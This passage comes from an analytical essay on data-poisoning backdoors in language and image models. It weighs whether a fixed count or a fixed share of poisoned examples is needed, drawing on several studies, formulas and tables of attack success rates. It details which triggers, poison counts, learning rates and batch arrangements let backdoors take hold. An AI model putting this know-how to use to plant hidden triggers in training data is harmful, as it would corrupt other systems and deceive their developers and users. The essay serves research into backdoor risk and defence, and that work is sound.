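RLHF also explicitly pulls the model towards its starting point by penalizing answers that the original model would have been unlikely to give. This resembles the one-weight example, except that training applies the penalty to each prompt separately. When triggered prompts become rarer, the reward and the penalty on those prompts lose weight at the same rate, so the balance between them stays the same.

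So the 5% threshold is not evidence about shares. But this backdoor did need about ten times as much poison to get into the language model as to corrupt the reward model. The attacker cannot choose the answers in the second stage, so the language model has to write a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. A narrower goal took less poison. When all the poisoned prompts were about murder, 3% was enough for prompts on that topic.

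Two other studies that report shares have the same limitation, because a lower share also meant fewer poisoned examples in each. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, found that code-writing models learn the dominant patterns in their data first and become sensitive to triggers later, as you would expect if rare examples have little influence. For one model and trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 58% with 1% of the data poisoned to 92% with 2% and 97% with 5%. For another model on the same task, the ASR at those shares was about 1%, 1% and 18%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of image trigger all had an ASR of 0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, although attacks at 1% worked.

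### Hidden traits without a trigger

A result by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) on subliminal learning, the kind of hidden transfer that Feng and colleagues studied, is harder to explain by counting examples. Typically, a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a student model trained on that data picks up the trait. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, which Schrodi co-wrote, the transfer nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait.

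Three quarters of the data still came from the biased teacher, so even if the unbiased lists replaced biased ones, the number of biased examples fell by only a quarter. That drop would hardly matter if the count alone determined the outcome and the original dataset was comfortably above the minimum. The clean data must therefore have caused most of the change.

The reply is that the experiment had no trigger. Both teachers answered the same kind of request, so nothing in a request indicated which teacher the student should imitate. The student had to learn a single way of answering, and every unbiased example pulled it away from the trait. A triggered backdoor doesn't force that compromise, because the model can behave one way with the trigger and another way without it. This reply is convincing for backdoors, but the result is still evidence that clean data can overcome a much larger amount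 of poisoned data when the two compete directly.

The authors of *Homeopathic Learning* also tested dilution with a trigger. Their biased lists answered prompts from a user called Michael, and the aim was to make the student speak German to anyone of that name. They kept 500 of these lists and varied the number of clean ones, with two runs for each setting:

| Clean lists | Poisoned share | Highest rate of German answers in each run |
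| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | 2.0% | 10%, 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.0% | 16%, 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0%, 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.25% | 0%, 2% |

This is dilution in the strict sense, and it weakened the backdoor. Supporters of the count view can reply that 500 examples were barely enough in this setup. Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 produced no German at all, while 1,500 withstood dilution. In the Llama formula from the fine-tuning experiments, dilution also does the most damage when the count is only just sufficient. Two runs per setting are not many, especially when one reached 10% and the other 24%, but the direction is clear enough to rule out the strongest version of the count view, in which clean data makes no difference at any count.

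### The same texts in a larger corpus

Research on memorisation provides a cleaner test during pretraining. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same texts, including book passages, biographies and test questions, into both datasets. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

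For the same number of copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset, and recommend protecting sensitive data by diluting it in a larger dataset.

It's difficult to dismiss this by saying that the clean data contradicted the inserted texts. Before training, the researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched any of them, to make sure that they knew the exact number of copies. They also compared models of the same size, so a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples could not hide the effect of the extra data. (That ability did show up separately: the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one at every number of copies.)

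Extra clean text probably weakens memorisation because the model forgets between one copy and the next. Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts in only part of the run. The final model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

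A defender of the count view would reply that learning a backdoor differs from memorising text. To reproduce a biography, a model has to retain details that occur nowhere else, while 250 different poisoned documents are all examples of the same simple rule. The Hubble results illustrate the difference, because the models could memorise test questions they had seen, but with a few small exceptions they got no better at unseen questions from the same tests. An attacker needs the model to learn a rule that works on inputs it has never seen.

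This reply limits what we can conclude about backdoors from the Hubble results, but the results are still evidence that dilution can matter even when nothing in the clean data contradicts the rare examples. They don't show that the number of copies must grow in proportion to the dataset. Hubble used only two dataset sizes, and its copy numbers mostly rise by factors of four, so a dataset five times as large might need five times as many copies or only two or three times as many.

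The 1-billion-parameter Hubble model was trained on 500 billion tokens, about 22 times the usual amount for its size. Souly and colleagues went no higher than twice the usual amount, so their results don't show what happens to a backdoor in a small model trained for much longer.

### Thresholds in mixed data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found the kind of threshold that the averaged loss suggests. They made up biographies, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They pretrained Pythia models on the mixture and measured how many facts the models completed correctly.

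A model with 410 million parameters trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies. When the biographies made up 30% or less of the data, the model recalled almost none of their facts. At 40%, it recalled 80% of them. A 70-million-parameter model, which trained on fewer biographies, showed a similar threshold between 25% and 30%, and the researchers found the same pattern in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

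More exposures did not make up for a low share. The 410-million-parameter model succeeded at a 40% share after seeing each biography about 100 times. At 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the training until it had seen each one about 200 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. The 70-million-parameter model failed at 20% even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. If only the number of exposures mattered, these longer runs should have succeeded.

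The researchers explain this with a model of limited capacity. A network with capacity M should use each additional unit of it wherever that lowers the average loss the most. Learning more about web text brings diminishing returns, which they describe with a power law whose exponent is α. A fact is worth learning only if it comes up often enough to beat what the same capacity would achieve on web text, so the lowest frequency at which the model learns it is

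threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

A model makes the best use of its capacity by ignoring any fact whose frequency is below the threshold, even if it has room for that fact. Gu and colleagues estimated the exponent, α + 1, at 1.283 from the loss on web text, but found 1.152 when they measured the thresholds directly. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

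This makes the share view much harder to refute with the main pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. If the share of poisoned data needed for a backdoor fell with model size at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, it would be about 35 times lower in the largest of these models than in the smallest, while the dataset was only 22 times larger. The number of poisoned documents needed would then fall by about a third, even though the share alone determined success. A nearly constant count across these four models is therefore roughly what we would expect under either view.

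The runs that varied the amount of data but not the model are more decisive. If a model of a given size could be backdoored only when poisoned documents exceeded a fixed share of its data, four times as much data would require four times as many poisoned documents. In the runs with half the usual data, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so the runs with double the usual data should have needed more than 400, but 250 were enough. The fine-tuning experiments are even stronger evidence against a threshold share in the range they covered.

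Gu and colleagues' results can still be right about facts, because their theory depends on each separate fact's share of the data, whereas every poisoned document teaches the same backdoor rule. They showed this effect of share by discarding nearly half of the biographies and giving the rest the same total space in the mixture. Recall in the 410-million-parameter model rose from almost nothing to 39.8% because each remaining biography appeared more often.

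As a rough comparison, each biography made up about one token in 3.2 million at the 40% share where the 410-million-parameter model succeeded. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model made up one token in 619,000, about five times as much, and the larger model should also have had a lower threshold. The 100 documents that failed in the 600-million-parameter model made up about one token in 71,000, so a threshold of this kind probably isn't why they failed.

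The biography experiments are therefore still evidence that a minimum share can exist, but that minimum may be lower than any share the backdoor experiments have tested. At the 30% share where the 410-million-parameter model still failed, each biography made up about one token in 4.3 million. If a backdoor had the same threshold in a model of that size, 250 poisoned documents would fall below that threshold once the dataset passed about 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly seven times the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used.

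## The explanation that clean data rarely contradicts the trigger

Even if only one training example in a million is poisoned, the poisoned examples may be the only ones that contain the trigger. In that case, everything the model learns directly about triggered inputs comes from the attacker. On this view, it is unsurprising that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, because clean examples without the trigger don't contradict them, however many there are.

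### The share among triggered inputs

Take the Llama experiment, in which Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. With 50 poisoned examples, their smallest and largest datasets had this make-up:

| Kind of request | Answer in the training data | Examples at N = 1,000 | Examples at N = 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, no trigger | Helpful answer | 900 | 99,900 |
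| Harmful, no trigger | Refusal | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful, with trigger | Compliance | 50 | 50 |

The poisoned share of the whole dataset falls from 5% to 0.05%. But in both datasets, half of the harmful requests have a compliant answer, and so do all of the harmful requests with the trigger. If a model can distinguish harmless requests, harmful requests without the trigger, and harmful requests with it, complying after the trigger lowers its loss at either dataset size.

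Now suppose that m clean examples also contain the trigger, each of them a harmful request followed by the trigger and a refusal. If the model complies with probability q on such requests, their total loss is

−k ln q − m ln(1 − q)

which is lowest where k/q = m/(1 − q), so the best prediction is

q = k/(k + m)

The size of the dataset does not appear in this formula. (The prediction is a probability, so it equals the attack success rate only if the model samples its answers at random. A model that always gave its likeliest answer would comply every time if k were above m, and never if k were below it.)

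Dataset size comes back in when clean data contains the trigger at a steady rate. Suppose there are 100 poisoned examples, and the attacker has carelessly chosen a phrase that also occurs in one of every 1,000 clean examples, always with a normal answer:

| Clean examples | Clean examples with the phrase (m) | Best prediction for the common phrase | Best prediction for a phrase absent from clean data |
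| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 91% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 100% |

If the trigger is the common phrase, an attacker who wants to keep the prediction at 50% needs ten times as many poisoned examples for ten times as much data, which matches the share hypothesis. The required number doesn't grow if the trigger is the secret phrase. Both hypotheses can therefore be right, for different triggers.

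Inputs are rarely identical, so a more general version of the formula uses densities, which describe how common inputs like x are in each kind of data. At an input x, the weight of the attacker's answer in the best prediction is

π × p_poison(x) / (π × p_poison(x) + (1 − π) × p_clean(x))

where π is the poisoned share. If p_clean(x) is zero, the weight is 1 for any π above zero. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, start from a mixture of this kind. They show that a trigger of a given strength works best when it moves inputs in the direction where clean data thins out fastest. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, even a tiny shift that way is enough. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) likewise concludes that triggered examples dominate most easily where clean data is sparse.

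This explanation concerns the best possible prediction, which training may not reach. In the theorems of Wang, Kundu and colleagues, the poisoned share, π, stays fixed as the dataset grows. They don't establish what happens when π shrinks towards zero, as it does when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. One of their bounds limits the error on triggered inputs to the average error over the whole poisoned dataset divided by π, plus a further term. With 50 poisoned examples in 100,000, a model with an average error of 0.05% would seem to have learned the data almost perfectly, but the bound would still allow it to get every triggered input wrong.

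The formula also doesn't explain why an attacker needs hundreds of examples, since a single poisoned example already makes up 100% of the evidence about triggered inputs. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few in pretraining. Hu and colleagues used a rare string as their trigger, which clean text can hardly have contradicted, yet 250 poisoned documents had no effect on their two smaller models, even when measured right after the first round of clean fine-tuning. This second result is weaker evidence, since that round may have erased the backdoor. The absence of contradiction could explain why the required number of poisoned examples stays flat as clean data grows, but something else must determine how large that number is.

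### Why unrelated training leaves the trigger alone

A model trains on the triggered examples only occasionally, and between them it takes thousands of steps on other text. For the backdoor to last, those steps must mostly leave it alone. To a first approximation, one clean gradient step changes the loss on a triggered input by

−(learning rate) × (gradient on the triggered input · gradient on the clean example)

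The dot in the middle is a dot product, which measures how much two directions overlap. The clean step strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point the same way and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. If they are at right angles (orthogonal), the product is zero and the clean step has almost no effect on the backdoor.

In a linear model, the overlap can be exactly zero. Suppose one input feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A gradient step changes that feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, so examples without the trigger don't change the weight, however many there are.

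Most weights in a large network serve many purposes, and a trigger made of invented words breaks down into ordinary tokens that occur in other text, so only their combination is new. Training on clean data can therefore affect weights that the trigger uses, but the large number of dimensions helps limit the interference. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions.

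Even with a cosine of 1/64, the effects of many clean steps can add up. Suppose 50 poisoned steps each push the backdoor forward by one unit, and 100,000 clean steps of the same size each move it forward or back by 1/64 of a unit. If the clean steps push in random directions, they largely cancel, and their total is about √100,000/64, or 5 units. If they all push against the backdoor, they total more than 1,500 units and overwhelm the 50 units from the poisoned steps. Near-orthogonality therefore protects a backdoor only when the small overlaps cancel, or when the model already handles the clean examples so well that they produce small steps.

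Storing a rare feature also interferes little with a model's other features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Two such features interfere only when both are present. If the trigger occurs in 50 examples out of 100,000 and another feature occurs independently in 1% of them, about 0.5 examples should contain both on average. The averaged-loss argument for a minimum share depends on the assumption that learning the backdoor makes the model slightly worse at everything else. If the trigger barely interferes with clean inputs, that harm could be close to zero, and so could the minimum share.

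The model does need spare capacity to learn a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines a classifier's memorisation capacity as the number of additional, irrelevant sets of inputs it could memorise while still classifying the real data correctly. Under the paper's assumptions, a backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero for triggered inputs.

The clearest mathematical result on overlap comes from Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They prove that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a linear classifier if its strength r (the length of its input vector) satisfies

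r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of clean examples, R is their maximum length, and C sets how heavily training counts errors relative to a penalty on large weights. τ is an upper limit on the cosine between the poisoned direction and any clean example. Together, the clean examples can push against the poison by at most nτR.

If τ is zero, n drops out and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. With R and C both equal to 1, a strength just above 1 is enough for any amount of clean data. If τ is 0.01, the required strength is about 10 for 1,000 clean examples and about 1,000 for 100,000. So in this theorem, even a small overlap makes the required strength grow in proportion to the amount of clean data.

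The bound describes a worst case, in which every clean example pushes the same way. On real datasets, Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with much weaker poison than the bound requires. The theorem also concerns the strength of a single poisoned example, and nobody can make a text document a thousand times stronger in this sense. It supports the general idea that clean data matters through its overlap with the trigger more than it supports any particular number of poisoned examples.

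Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this explanation. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) scores 14 backdoor attacks on an image classifier by how close to orthogonal they are to the ordinary task, and identifies this property as a key characteristic of backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) estimates the backdoor's direction by averaging a classifier's internal features over ordinary images and over the same images with the trigger, then subtracting one average from the other. Moving along this direction strongly raised the score of the attacker's chosen class and hardly changed the others.

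However, Abad and colleagues also found that quite different patterns could reach the same direction. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, patterns optimised to reach that direction still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ordinary images are unlikely to reach it by accident, but the trigger's absence from clean data does not by itself show that clean data never affects the backdoor.

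### Image generators and rare concepts

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about text-to-image models. These models train on hundreds of millions of captioned images, but only a small part of that data concerns any one subject, which the paper calls concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, "dog" is associated with about 0.1% of the images, and more than 92% of the concepts the paper examined are associated with less than 0.04% each, or 240,000 images. An attacker who wants to change what the model draws for one word has to compete only with images of that subject and of related things, such as wolves or puppies in the case of "dog".

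The target is an ordinary word that any user might type, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The word's ordinariness makes the case useful here, because m is well above zero and the researchers could measure it.

The first attack used plainly mismatched pictures and captions, on a model trained from scratch on a million pairs. The average concept had 2,260 related clean examples. An automatic classifier judged that 77% of the generated images no longer showed the requested concept with 500 poisoned examples, and 92% with 1,000. The formula k/(k + m) would give only 18% and 31%.

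Shan and colleagues then made each poisoned image more influential and varied the amount of related clean data. The number of poisoned images needed for a success rate above 90% rose linearly with the amount of related clean data, and was on average about 2% of it. The formula predicts this proportional increase, because related clean data dilutes the poison. But to reach 90%, the formula would require nine poisoned examples for every clean one, about 450 times as many as the attack needed. It assumes that all examples have equal influence, whereas Shan and colleagues argue that consistent poison has more influence than varied clean images, whose effects partly cancel.

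A further experiment seems at first to conflict with concept sparsity. The researchers took three models that had already seen an average of 986,000 clean images per concept and continued training them on 100,000 new pairs. The attack had a success rate of 85% with 750 of the simple poisoned examples, which is less than 0.1% of the number of clean images the models had seen for each concept.

But the earlier images were not part of the new training run. If the new pairs had roughly the same mix of subjects as a 600-million-image dataset, about 160 of them would have concerned any one concept, and 750 poisoned examples would have outnumbered those by more than four to one. Clean data seems to counteract the poison mainly when the model trains on it at the same time or afterwards. This fits the Pythia experiment, in which four times as much earlier clean training made a model no harder to backdoor.

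### Triggers that also occur in clean data

If clean data weakens a backdoor by contradicting its trigger, rare triggers should work better than common ones at the same level of poisoning. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tested four ordinary words as triggers in a dataset of film reviews, keeping the poisoned share at 5%. The backdoor grew stronger as the trigger word became rarer, from "strong", the most common, to "vigorous", the rarest. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that triggers made of rarer tokens also had higher success rates in models that write descriptions of computer code, and that they caused fewer false activations on clean code. In that study, 20 poisoned examples among 300,000 were enough for a success rate above 80%.

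In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested three triggers in two models trained on DNA sequences. One trigger never worked in one of the models. The researchers attribute this to the trigger's final token, which was among the most common in the training data, so the model had already learned many other continuations for it. The same trigger worked in the other model, which divides DNA into tokens differently.

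However, one of their triggers was a sequence that occurs in none of the training genomes. It should have been the easiest to learn, but it needed the most poison in both models. The researchers paired this trigger with a more complicated output than the others, which may have taken longer to learn. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that only a trigger's rarity matters. A completely unfamiliar sequence may be harder for a model to recognise.

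A more direct test is to put the trigger into correctly labelled data. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that such examples weaken the link between the trigger and the target and can greatly lower the attack's success rate.

### Refusals that grew with the poison

None of the clean data in the Llama experiment contained the trigger, so m was zero throughout. The clean examples closest to the poison were the refusals, and their number grew with the poison count rather than with the amount of clean data, because the researchers matched them to the poisoned examples.

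The result might differ with a real dataset. If refusals made up a steady 1% of the clean data, a dataset of 1,000 examples would contain about ten refusals, and a dataset of 100,000 about 1,000. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of harmful requests answered compliantly in the training data would then fall from 83% at the smaller size to less than 5% at the larger. In the actual experiment, it was 50% at both sizes. A model that perfectly separated triggered requests from the others would be unaffected, but real models generalise, so training on 1,000 refusals also teaches them to refuse harmful requests whatever text follows.

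The language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo are a partial answer, because the clean data most like the poison did grow in those runs, and the required number of poisoned examples still stayed between 50 and 90. A variation on the formula shows roughly how little each clean example can have counted. Suppose an ordinary question has a small fraction s of the influence of a question that contains the trigger and still gets an English answer. The best prediction is then roughly k/(k + sN). Since 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at N = 100,000, s must have been below 0.000225. It would therefore have taken more than 4,400 ordinary questions to match the influence of one triggered question with an English answer.

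This calculation is rough and doesn't establish why the influence was so low. GPT-3.5-turbo already answered English questions in English before the experiment, so the extra examples taught it almost nothing new, and examples that a model already gets right produce small gradient steps. Data that taught it something new might have interfered more.

### A hundred examples of the opposite behaviour

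Souly and colleagues also tested clean data that opposed the backdoor, to imitate alignment training on a small scale. In alignment training, developers teach a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. German stood in for harmful behaviour in these experiments, so they wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. They took the questions from the same collection as before but left out any used in the earlier runs.

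They started with two backdoored versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one trained on 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other on 180. They then fine-tuned both on up to 1,000 of the new examples, using the same settings as in the original poisoning. Between 50 and 100 examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably. After 100 examples, its success rate had dropped below 30%, but not to zero.

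The new examples did not contain the trigger, so m was still zero in the formula, and the best prediction for a triggered question was still a German answer. The backdoor weakened anyway, so the strict conditional-share argument is wrong about this case. Gradient overlap explains the result better. A backdoor connects a trigger to a behaviour, and training can interfere with either one. The German questions shared nothing with the trigger, but they taught the model to avoid answering in German, the behaviour that the backdoor was supposed to produce.

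The 100 examples probably weakened the backdoor mostly through their content, although any further training after the poison might have weakened it too. Souly and colleagues don't report a comparison with 100 ordinary questions at that point, but their earlier runs provide a rough one. With 90 poisoned examples at random positions among 100,000, about 1,100 ordinary questions follow the last poisoned one on average, and the success rate at the end of that run was still above 80%.

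The researchers repeated the test on Pythia, the open model they had poisoned partway through pretraining. Because Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions, they first fine-tuned some versions on 52,000 general instructions. Training on all 2,000 opposing examples cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, with or without the instruction stage. The researchers caution that OpenAI's service probably changes only a small set of GPT-3.5-turbo's weights, which could make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

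Neither version of the test mixed the opposing examples with the poison from the start, so the number needed in that setting is unknown. But if they worked about as well there, a dataset with one opposing example per thousand would contain one at N = 1,000 and 100 at N = 100,000. The same 90 poisoned examples might then succeed in the small dataset and mostly fail in the large one, even though the trigger never appeared in the clean data of either.

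## The explanation that a few consistent updates are enough

If clean data never contradicts the trigger, even one poisoned example is unopposed evidence about how to respond to triggered inputs, yet attackers need dozens or hundreds. This may be because each example moves the weights only slightly, so the backdoor starts to work only once enough small updates in the same direction have added up. On this view, the fixed number of poisoned examples is the number of updates needed to reach that point.

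### Adding up the updates in one pass

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the average gradient over the batch. If every poisoned example pushes towards the backdoor with strength g, and a batch holds B examples, then one poisoned example moves the model by ηg/B in that direction. A single pass through the data uses each of the k poisoned examples once, so

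total push = η × g × k / B

If the backdoor starts to work at some total push s\*, the attacker needs k\* = s\* × B / (η × g) poisoned examples. Dataset size isn't in the formula, so the number is the same whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number is larger when the learning rate η is low, the batch size B is large, or each example teaches the behaviour only weakly (a small g).

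The result changes if the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, T, whatever the size of the dataset. An average batch of B examples contains πB poisoned ones, where π is the poisoned share, so the total push is η × g × π × T. Suppose the model trains for 1,000 steps on batches of 32 examples drawn at random, or 32,000 examples in total. If the dataset has 10,000 examples and 100 are poisoned, the model trains on poisoned examples about 320 times. If the dataset has 100,000 examples and the same 100 are poisoned, it trains on them about 32 times. Some of the disagreement between the count and share hypotheses therefore depends on whether more data also means more training, as it did in the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

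When training lasts several epochs, the formula counts every use of a poisoned example, including repeats. A comparison in *Homeopathic Learning* fits this. In one set of runs, the model trained once on each of 50,000 poisoned number lists and a million clean ones. In two other sets, it trained ten times on each of 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones. All the runs took about 8,200 steps and included 50,000 uses of poisoned lists. The average rate of German answers was 84% with the larger dataset, and 72% and 77% in the two sets with the smaller one, so repeats were nearly as effective as new examples.

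The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results is also consistent with this explanation. Each poisoned example shrinks the formula's exponent by 14% at any dataset size, as you would expect if similar updates each removed the same fraction of the remaining error. Other formulas could fit the same data, so this is only weak evidence.

### How forgetting brings the share back

The calculation so far assumes that clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged. Suppose instead that each clean step removes a small fraction of it. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

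Let s be the strength of the backdoor and λ the rate at which clean steps weaken it, so that each one removes a fraction ηλ of s. When nearly all the data is clean, an average step changes s by η(πg − λs). Starting from zero, the strength after T = N/B steps is

s = (πg/λ) × (1 − e^(−ηλT))

If ηλT is small, the bracket is close to ηλT, so λ cancels and s is ηgk/B, the same total push as before. If ηλT is large, the bracket is close to 1 and s is πg/λ. The poisoned steps then add as much as the clean steps remove, and the strength depends only on the share.

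Now set ηλ to 0.00001 and the batch size to 32, and suppose that 50 poisoned examples would be enough if the model forgot nothing:

| Dataset size (N) | Steps (T) | Part of the total push that remains | Poisoned examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 31 | 99.98% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 98.5% | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 31,250 | 86% | 58 |
| 10,000,000 | 312,500 | 31% | 163 |
| 100,000,000 | 3,125,000 | 3.2% | 1,563 |

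As the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the required number of poisoned examples rises by one. From 10 million to 100 million, it rises almost tenfold. The growth speeds up around a dataset size of N = B/(ηλ), which is 3.2 million here. A researcher who tested only the smaller datasets would therefore find that the required number is constant, while one who tested only the largest would find that it is a nearly constant share of the data.

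This makes extrapolating from the fine-tuning results risky. The Llama formula gives about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 for a dataset of 100 million. With forgetting at the rate in the table, the number needed would instead rise from the same 30 to about 940 at 100 million. Up to 100,000 examples, the two predictions differ by only about three.

The experiments put some limit on how fast forgetting can be. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, they used batches of one, so their largest dataset took 100,000 steps. The number of poisoned examples needed rose by a factor of at most 1.8 between the smallest dataset and the largest. In this model of forgetting, ηλ must therefore be below about 0.000013, so the rate in the table is close to the fastest that is consistent with those runs.

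A constant rate of forgetting is also a strong assumption. In one of their Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor faded roughly logarithmically after the poisoning stopped, so forgetting slowed over time. This slowdown would move the change to larger datasets. Clean data that teaches the opposite behaviour would increase λ and move the change to smaller datasets.

### Poisoned examples in the same batch

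According to the formula for the total push, 500 poisoned examples have the same effect in one batch as in 500 separate batches. Souly and colleagues tested something close to this on Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 examples. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they inserted such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

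At a given density of poisoned examples within poisoned batches, the gap between those batches did not noticeably change how many poisoned examples the models needed to learn the backdoor. This held even with four clean batches in between, which suggests that forgetting is slow over short gaps. At higher densities, the models needed more poisoned examples but only slightly fewer training steps.

Souly and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further work, that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A plausible reason is that all the gradients in a batch are computed from the same weights. Five hundred similar examples in one batch then produce much the same gradient many times over, while five batches of 100 let each step adjust for the effect of the previous one. Souly and colleagues expect this to matter little in realistic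 attacks, where few poisoned examples would share a batch.

Batching could still matter in the smallest fine-tuning datasets. With 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 and batches of 32, an average of about 25 of the roughly 31 batches contain any poison. With the same 50 among 100,000, nearly every poisoned example is in a batch of its own, so there are about 50 poisoned steps. Dilution therefore doubled the number of poisoned steps in the Llama experiment, even though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. If the number of poisoned steps is what matters, this increase could have hidden some forgetting in the larger datasets. The German runs on GPT-3.5-turbo don't have this problem because they used batches of one, so every poisoned example had its own step at every dataset size.

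A result in *Homeopathic Learning* contradicts the hypothesis. The researchers trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists for ten epochs and varied only the batch size, with three runs for each:

| Batch size | Gradient steps (rounded) | Poisoned lists in an average batch | Peak rate of German answers, best run | Peak rate, other two runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 3,900 | 1.27 | 24% | 24% and 2% |
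| 128 | 7,900 | 0.64 | 30% | none |
| 64 | 15,700 | 0.32 | none | none |
| 32 | 31,400 | 0.16 | none | none |
| 16 | 62,800 | 0.08 | none | none |

The smaller batches gave the model more steps, including more on poisoned data, but the backdoor never appeared. The forgetting model can't explain this either, because in that model extra steps at the same share can only increase s. The backdoor possibly failed because these lists contain no German, only a faint statistical trace of the model that wrote them. The trace in a single list may be too weak to stand out from the list's random details unless a step averages over several lists. An ordinary poisoned example, with a visible German answer, shouldn't need such averaging. Even these lists don't strictly need to average one per batch, since 1,500 of them still worked when a batch held only 0.48 on average.

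The two studies also used very different densities of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues saw the effect with 100 to 500 in a batch, while the change in *Homeopathic Learning* occurred at around one per batch. The best density could be somewhere in between and could depend on how clearly each example shows the behaviour.

### The learning rate

The formula predicts that halving the learning rate should double the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues tested this with the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo, using 1,000 training examples. OpenAI's service let them change the learning rate through a multiplier, which they had set to 2 in their main runs. Reaching an ASR above 80% took 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16 and 90 at a multiplier of 1.

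This explanation predicts that a learning rate 16 times lower would require 16 times as many poisoned examples, but it required only 4.5 times as many. (The researchers tested counts in steps of ten, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 9.) One possible reason is that large steps partly overshoot. Another is that a model needs a minimum number of different examples to learn what they have in common, however much each one changes it.

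Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, in a dataset of 10,000. Souly and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with one that fell steadily during training. The results were similar when the poisoned examples were at random positions. When they all came at the end, the attack was much less effective with the falling rate, which the researchers attribute to the small updates in that part of the run. This is consistent with the idea that each poisoned example's effect is proportional to the learning rate when the model trains on it.

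Pythia is a partial exception. Its learning rate was higher earlier in pretraining. But when versions from different stages each trained at their original rate, they took roughly the same number of fully poisoned batches to reach a high attack success rate, though the earliest version's results were noisier. This comparison is coarse because four batches were enough for a strong backdoor when all the versions trained at the same low rate.

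A fair test of dilution therefore has to keep the learning rate and batch size the same for every dataset, as Souly and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments.

### Why models can learn a trigger early

A small number of updates can be enough only if they point the same way. Every poisoned example has the same trigger, followed by the same change in behaviour, while everything else varies. Suppose each poisoned gradient has one part that all the examples share and another, of equal length, that comes from its own question and answer. Over k examples, the shared parts add up to k times that length. The other parts point in random directions and mostly cancel, so they add up to only about √k times that length. A single example therefore pushes the model as much towards its own details as towards the backdoor, but after 100 examples the total push towards the backdoor is about ten times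 as large as the total push from the details.

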